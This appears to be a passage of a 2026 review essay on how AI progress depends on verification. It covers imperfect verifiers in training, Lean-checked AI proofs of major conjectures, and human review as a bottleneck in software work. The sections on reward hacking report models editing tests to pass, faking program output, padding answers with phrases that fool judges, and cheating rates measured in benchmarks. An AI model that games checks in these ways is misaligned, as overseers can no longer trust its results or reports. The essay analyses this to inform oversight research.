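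Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20% of the groups of attempts, the model's final score fell by less than one percentage point, although the margin of error included a loss of almost three points.

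The result was different when the tests were replaced with a judge, a model that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen model started at 0.487. Training raised its best score to 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion weights and only 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. Each judge had a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain with the smaller judge was almost half lower than with the real tests.

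Judges' errors do more damage than random ones because they tend to recur, and training can exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a flaw by training models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that gave full marks to any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that a model that reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound verifier stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python".

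With "Certainly", the model learned to open every answer with the word and still did the arithmetic. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from. With "python", it learned to write a program for the sum and make up the program's output. Very few answers triggered the flaw at the start, so a developer who measured the verifier's error rate before training would have seen no warning.

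The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a model judge tended to approve answers that opened as if careful reasoning would follow. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Across the 58 studies, they conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

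### Reward hacking

A model that exploits a flaw in the verifier is reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) attributes the general problem to the use of proxies. Developers want working code and helpful conversation, but they can measure only whether the code passes its tests and whether users give high ratings.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program. Three legitimate attempts fail, and in the fourth the model edits the tests so that they pass. The training program rewards the fourth attempt exactly as it would a real repair, so the model becomes more likely to edit tests. Reward hacking is therefore a particular danger on hard problems, because the model produces few real solutions for training to reinforce instead.

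In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a model had 20 independent opportunities a day, it would cheat at least once on 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%, and on 57% of days at a rate of 4.1%.

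Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the next-lowest rate was 39%, and Grok's was 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. True rates may be higher where researchers rely on software to detect cheating, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own rates as lower bounds.

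Still, such large differences between leading models suggest that greater ability alone doesn't explain cheating. AISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests and attributes much of the cheating to how developers train their models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Reward hacking can slow progress by wasting training, and it can make progress look faster than it is by raising test scores. Developers can close many of the loopholes that allow it. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, and another that cut cheating on agent tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. But each repair covers only loopholes already found. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes a large Claude model deliberately trained on tasks with such loopholes,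 states that the industry has no general solution.

### Tasks without an exact check

Medical advice, legal analysis and fiction have no answer key that covers every good response. Developers have to build a substitute to use reinforcement learning in these areas. Gupta and Joshi collect results for several of these substitutes.

A trained verifier is a model taught to compare answers with a reference. It mostly helps where an exact check nearly works but is too rigid, for example when a program rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In mathematics, adding a trained verifier to a fixed rule, or replacing the rule with one, raised final accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The largest gain came from a small verifier that reviewed only the answers the rule had rejected. It slowed each training step by only 6%.

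A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, such as whether a reply about chest pain tells the patient to seek urgent help. A model judge marks each criterion, and the training program adds up the marks. Training results depend on the quality of the rubric. On HealthBench, a medical test, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without reference answers.

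In one study that used a weak judge to grade answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge avoided this problem, but when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The model had learned to satisfy rubrics that left out much of what makes an answer good, which a better judge can't fix.

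Even a large gain may not be real when a model grades the outputs. In one experiment, a model trained against a reasoning judge won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test, partly because its outputs fooled both that judge and the stronger judge that was supposed to catch this.

Another approach uses no judge and bases the reward on the probability the model assigns to a known good answer after its own reasoning. On general questions, this reward distinguished answers that people considered right from those they considered wrong with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A fixed rule scored 0.61 and a model judge 0.69. The method extends training beyond mathematics and code, but someone must still supply the good answers.

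Imperfect judges can still help train models. In one study, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved the model they trained, while those at 81% or below made it worse. If that pattern holds elsewhere, training could start to work in a field fairly suddenly once judges become accurate enough. Song and colleagues found that stronger models are better judges, which gives some reason to expect this, although the models being judged are also getting stronger and their mistakes harder to see.

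### Whether other fields progress more slowly

Verifier's law predicts slower progress where checking is hard, and some of the evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI found its acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and METR's November update found models weaker at work that needs judgement. However, METR's result describes how good the models are at such work, not how quickly they are improving.

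One of the few figures for improvement over time comes from the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects from freelance websites, including some that are hard to check automatically, such as 3D renderings. IT Brew reports that the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in autumn 2025 and about a fifth a year later.

The agents' odds of success rose almost tenfold, from about 1:39 to 1:4. On METR's software tasks, the fastest trend in the January data had time horizons growing 17-fold a year. With the slope METR found for Opus 4.5, that would multiply the odds of success on any given task by about five each year. Progress on freelance work therefore doesn't look slower, even though success rates are much lower. The comparison is crude, because a rate as low as 2.5% depends on a handful of projects, and odds rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks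 are all about equally hard.

Fields without a good automatic check might still keep up, because the law is about reinforcement learning and pretraining needs no verifier. Base models improved quickly in 2026, and a better base model can help with an essay as well as a proof. Some skills that models learn on checkable tasks, such as keeping track of a long job, probably carry over too. Fields without a good check probably gained less from the rise of reasoning models and will probably remain less reliable, but the available measurements do not show that they are falling further behind.

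## Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

If models improve fastest where checking is easy and reliable, they should have gone furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. In 2026, AI helped settle hundreds of open problems, including two of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

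### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians used to check the most famous of these results, is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, definitions or theorems already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the writer must supply a number whose double is the sum. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, that number is m + n, and the kernel confirms from the rules of arithmetic that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). It would reject m + 2n however persuasive the surrounding text, so the trick of opening an answer with "Thought Process:" would not work here.

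People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" when typing it into Lean, the statement would allow zero and be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would then accept a one-line disproof of the mistyped statement, even though the theorem itself is true.

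Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and that many of the rest concerned entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth having. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem before anyone could solve it.

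A statement is usually far shorter than its proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A person can read the nine lines carefully and let Lean's kernel check the proof.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that blow-up never happens, while proving C or D would show that it can, with a smooth outside force allowed to act on the fluid.

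OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company proved C and D. OpenAI gave the proof and disproof versions to separate groups of agents running on an unreleased model. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one, gave them the Euler solution, and periodically gathered the groups' most useful ideas and passed them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

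The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Willison calculated that the 300 billion used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, more than six times the prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used AI to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing of this work. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The forcing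 method came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The dispute matters less for judging what models can produce, because the agents still had to construct the proof, whoever deserves credit for the idea.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. This result is stronger, since a force of zero is one of the smooth forces that version C allows. Terence Tao, a leading expert on these equations, outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and describes it as one of the routes that mathematicians expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

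### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin strip at the edge of the region where they might lie. Then OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis and its extension to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

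Alpöge and Claude released their proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes the checks, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran. He confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis was not among its assumptions. Two independently written checkers accepted the proof, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem for about six weeks, roughly 2,000 times as long as the slower check took.

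The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument. Nobody had read the proof from beginning to end, and Alpöge did not understand all of it. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

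A person may also have been close to a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that still had gaps.

### Counting the solved problems

Famous cases could mislead if companies publicise only their successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so the annual rate was 16 times the record.

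Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can search for by trial and error, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, among the 372 problems covered by the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6.

Ranking problems by how often they are mentioned favours old or well-known ones. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare pairs of problems for importance. OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs of 90 of these 500 problems, so the increase in apparent proofs doesn't seem to depend on one way of ranking.

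The count can't show how the trend will continue, because at 32 every six months the top 100 would run out in just over another year.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and released results on 372. It counts 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it posed. Proofs for most of the others would have been just as easy to check, so verification was probably not the limit. The average solution took only about three hours of ordinary computing, and more computing might have solved others. The failures may be more informative than the successes, but OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out.

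P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and part of the Yang–Mills problem remain open. Mathematicians also don't know whether there is an upper limit on the ranks of elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. A curve's rank is the number of independent points with rational coordinates needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set.

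Models are well suited to searching for curves of high rank. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces the prompt that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used, which asks for the coefficients of a curve and 30 points on it. A program can check that the points are independent. People took from 2006 to 2024 to raise the record from 28 to 29. With Claude, Alpöge and Howell reached 30 and then 31 within three days in August 2026 (Spider's Web, *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami*, 2026). Finding more such curves can't show whether ranks have an upper limit.

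### Old ideas in new combinations

In the work on the Riemann proof, Lean could reject a faulty step and Claude could then try again. The proof therefore shows how far a model can get with a checker and a mathematician, but not what it can write unaided.

The Navier–Stokes agents' work is closer to a test of the models' own judgement, because they developed their argument before the 17 hours of formalisation. They could still run code while developing it.

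It is harder to tell whether the proofs contain new ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says OpenAI's October result on the zeta function combines many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The full Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Tao's early impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics.

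In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative, and also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. If so, anyone who dismisses the models' work as recombination would also have to dismiss much of human mathematics.

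These results seem to refute the strong claim that a next-token predictor can't produce anything new. They don't show whether models can choose good questions, because people posed the problems.

### Refereeing what nobody has read

A referee normally checks whether a proof is right. When a Lean proof exists and correctly states the theorem, the referee still has to work out why the theorem is true and what else the argument could be used for. This can be hard. After Lean had confirmed the forced Euler proof, Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, and the pair went through the mathematics step by step to rewrite it.

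Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, because companies train the models to find answers and not to help people understand them (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026)). Some AI results are much harder to understand than others. Mathematicians quickly understood Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with AI in July, and saw from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, AI produced major progress on Hadamard matrices, but with no indication of how it had been achieved.

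Reading the original Riemann proof at one line a second would take 201 days without a break. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut it to 300,000 lines, then compressed the code as far as they could, to 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same rate. The most compressed code is not necessarily the clearest, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods for other mathematicians.

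Most of OpenAI's October papers still need human referees because their results lack complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues say 42% of the results have one, while Hindustan Times counts 127 problems, or about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and working through them will probably take years.

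Mathematicians disagree about whether companies should produce proofs at this rate. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without adding understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. OpenAI says it drew on advice from a group of nine mathematicians before the October release, and promised to fund conferences on the results. But according to *Slopocalypse*, a scathing blog post, one of the group's main requests was to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

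The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open conjectures because they fear bots will collect them, and that others publish early so that AI doesn't get to a result first. Keating wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of people work together to understand one set of results.

### How far this carries

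Theoretical computer science is one of the few fields where a goal can be stated briefly and exactly, and where a persuasive but wrong answer will fail the check. It has seen a similar run of results. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI presented proofs, a day apart, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about which calculations a computer can do efficiently (Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*).

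People can also use Lean to prove that a program meets a written specification, but for most programs they would find it much harder to write down exactly what they want than to state the Riemann hypothesis.

Physicists need experiments to choose between theories that are equally sound on paper. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is about 0.3% of the tokens used for the Navier–Stokes proof, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit. Even if the attempt had succeeded, the theory would still have needed testing, and faster reasoning doesn't speed up slow experiments.

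Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that philosophers have no agreed set of important open questions, so nobody could count how many a model had answered.

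## Human checking as a limit on progress

Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines in minutes, but most work has no such checker. If a person must approve a model's output before it is used, faster models eventually stop helping because the person becomes the slowest part of the process. This argument assumes that output grows with computing power while the hours people have for checking do not. It also assumes that unchecked output is worth little; otherwise, an organisation could benefit from checking less.

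### An economic model of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the fullest version of the argument. They hold that growth is now limited by "human verification bandwidth", meaning how much work people can validate and take responsibility for. Their model numbers all tasks from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task i two costs:

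cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t / S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to the machines, w is an expert's wage, and S is the expert's experience. The feedback time t is how long it takes to see that good work is good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A firm gives a task to agents if automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if verification costs less than a budget B, which rises with what a failure would cost the firm.

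Suppose that people can affordably check 40% of tasks, spread evenly over the range of difficulty. When agents can cheaply do half of all tasks, 20% are both automated and checkable, and 30% are automated but too expensive to check. When agents can do everything, those shares rise to 40% and 60%. More computing power alone can't raise the share that is both automated and checkable above 40%.

The model also predicts that checking will become more expensive. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if agents do half of that work and people get no other practice in its place, S eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. Meanwhile, experts' corrections become training data, which makes more tasks cheap to automate.

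Catalini and colleagues' equations put no strict cap on the value of AI output, although they write that it is "strictly capped" by verification. If the checkable share stays at 40%, ten times as many agents do ten times as much verified work. The model combines this work with human oversight in a formula where more of one input can always partly make up for a shortage of the other. If verified work has a weight of 0.7, ten times as much of it with the same amount of oversight gives about five times as much effective labour (10^0.7), and there is no upper limit.

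In this model, the work by agents that people don't check can hold the economy back, because some of it does damage. If human oversight and knowledge stay fixed, the damage grows in proportion to the number of agents, while useful output grows more slowly. Past some point, additional agents do more harm than good. A firm could avoid this by not using agents it can't check, but Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use them anyway, because other people would bear much of the damage.

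A deeper problem is that the bottleneck exists partly by definition. Once somebody turns a check into a measurement, such as a software test, it counts as machine work in the model, so human verification is whatever machines can't yet do. The model can't show how large that remainder is or how fast it is shrinking. It also assumes that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi's review gives some support for this, but how much it matters in practice is an empirical question.

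### How much an unautomated share slows the whole

A simpler calculation does give a cap. Suppose that 70% of the time on a job goes into producing the work and 30% into checking it. If production becomes ten times faster and checking doesn't change, then

time = 0.7/10 + 0.3 = 0.37

speed-up = 1/0.37 = 2.7

If human checking takes 0.3 of the time a job requires, the job can never become more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times faster, even if production becomes instant. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel. The limit rises a lot if checking also becomes faster.

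| Production | Checking | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | unchanged | 2.7 |
| Instant | unchanged | 3.3 |
| 10 times faster | 3 times faster | 5.9 |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 |
| Instant | 10 times faster | 33 |

In the first row, checking takes up 81% of the remaining time, so making it three times faster more than doubles the overall speed, while further gains in production add little. This gives companies a strong reason to automate checking next, and the cap lasts only as long as they fail to do so. The cap limits speed rather than ability, since work continues at up to 3.3 times the old pace.

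### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave its engineers twelve months to double their output with AI. The company measured output as merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

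To estimate how much of the gain came from AI, they compared how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. The size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

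These figures imply that the number of pull requests people commented on rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Human attention was as scarce as the argument implies, with the typical reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout. But this scarcity did not limit the pace of changes, because the company merged the extra ones anyway.

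The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which suggests that less checking did not let many more bad changes through. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught few problems, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. Harm may still appear later, since He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Some results suggest that human checking is a bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same authors. But this bottleneck can't easily explain why AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not clearly different from zero. The models may have been less useful in older code.

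The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, but it was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before agents were in use.

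### More code than software

The gains look much smaller when researchers count finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They compared AI users with similar developers before and after adoption. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

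According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the increase shrank even more, from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. With human effort held constant and the weights of 70% and 30% used above, X times as much AI work gives

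output = (0.7 · X^r + 0.3)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times as much AI work | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the economic model of Catalini and colleagues) | 5.0 | none |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 (the estimate from GitHub) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The weights are only an example, but the result depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.25 and the division of labour stays the same, making agents more productive soon gains almost nothing. The division of labour is unlikely to stay the same for long, because developers keep handing more of the human part to agents.

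The human part also includes far more than checking, such as deciding what to build and fitting it into an existing product. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, reports that the slow step there moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. Counting releases may understate the gain, because releases may be getting bigger. If commits rise 180% and releases 30%, the average release contains more than twice as many commits.

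In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Faster checking would not raise total use if people already have all the apps they have time for.

### Rewrites that nobody could have read in full

Some very large projects have needed little human checking per line. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

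Reading the million or so new lines at one a second would have taken nearly 12 days without a break, longer than the whole project. Most of the checking therefore had to come from elsewhere:

- Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million separate checks.
- The Rust compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused many of Bun's bugs.
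- At least two copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.

Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When the same kind of mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting each case by hand.

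The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that performed an update inside an assertion, a check that a condition is true. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive. The two lines looked almost identical, and the Rust line worked in the developers' version.

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent was more gradual. It produced 800,000 lines of Rust (Toub, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). The work took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub continued to release new versions (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Each pull request averaged more than 6,000 lines, too many for a reviewer to examine line by line.

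Both projects are unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. Danjou makes this point about a smaller project in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*. A port keeps the original's behaviour and tests, which contain years of decisions about odd cases that a rewrite from scratch would throw away. Even so, Danjou's port took a month of review.

A web browser that agents built at Cursor shows what can happen without such a guide. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 1.3 million lines in six days, and that the browser could display Google's home page. But it had many bugs, and a maintainer of another browser engine called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" that could never support a real browser engine. It is easy to test whether a page appears on the screen, but much harder to test whether engineers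 will be able to build on the design for years.

### Making human attention go further

These cases suggest that people can supervise far more work if they check the process and leave most individual results to software. Better tests help most, because a person writes a test once and a computer can run it on every later change. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and models can learn to exploit the gaps.

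AI reviewers can cover cases that tests miss. At Bun, an AI reviewer noticed that code which had already compiled would free the same memory twice. Claude had both written and reviewed the code, so a review can be useful even when the writer and reviewer are the same model. However, nobody measured how many faults both copies missed, and the tests would have caught some of the faults that reviewers missed.

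Sampling works well for measuring average quality. If a reviewer picks 300 changes at random and finds no serious fault, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious faults is below 1%. This holds whether the agents made 3,000 changes or 3 million, so human hours need not grow with the output. But a reviewer who samples 300 of 30,000 changes leaves 99% of them unread and misses any faults they contain. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to check thousands of small, reversible edits, but a poor one for software where one mistake could be disastrous.

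Companies are also rebuilding their development systems to handle the larger volume of code. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* reports that seven people at Anthropic built new systems for storing and reviewing code in five months, while the amount of code merged each day grew tenfold. At Google, AI wrote 75% of new code by spring 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and the company said that human developers still reviewed it (The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). These figures don't measure how carefully people read the code.

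### Weaker judges and stronger models

All these methods become harder to trust if the models know more than the people checking them. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

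share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers, the strong model has recovered half the gap. With the best method tested on language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor. This is probably because the strong model already had the relevant abilities from pretraining, so the weak answers only had to indicate which task to do. The method recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to the vague judgement developers most need.

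A judge can also get help from the models it is judging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about a story that the judges couldn't read, and two stronger models that could read it argued for different answers. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Checking the arguments was evidently easier than answering unaided, but a story contains evidence that debaters can quote, and a business strategy may not.

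The training experiment by Plesner and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since training with a judge half the size of the model still produced about half the gain that training with real tests did. All three experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see how far the judge had gone wrong, which a company could not do when supervising a model on work that nobody can check.

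### Where the limit applies

Human checking does not limit training on tasks with a sound automatic check. A person has to write the tests or state the theorem, but the training program can then score millions of attempts without further help. Models can therefore keep improving at programming and mathematics even if people never read most of their output and referees have a backlog of proofs to review.

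On vaguer tasks, the time people need to judge answers can limit training directly. If a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, a million answers take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Developers avoid most of this work by having people judge a sample and training a model to judge the rest. The number of human hours then matters less than how well that model has learned what people value.

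Human checking will probably limit progress longest where somebody has to take responsibility. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert checks in health care, finance and defence, where failures are expensive and regulators are strict. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis even after this review stopped improving accuracy, because patients want someone to answer for mistakes. Such a rule would slow the use of AI however good the models became.

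## Success on real work compared with success on tests

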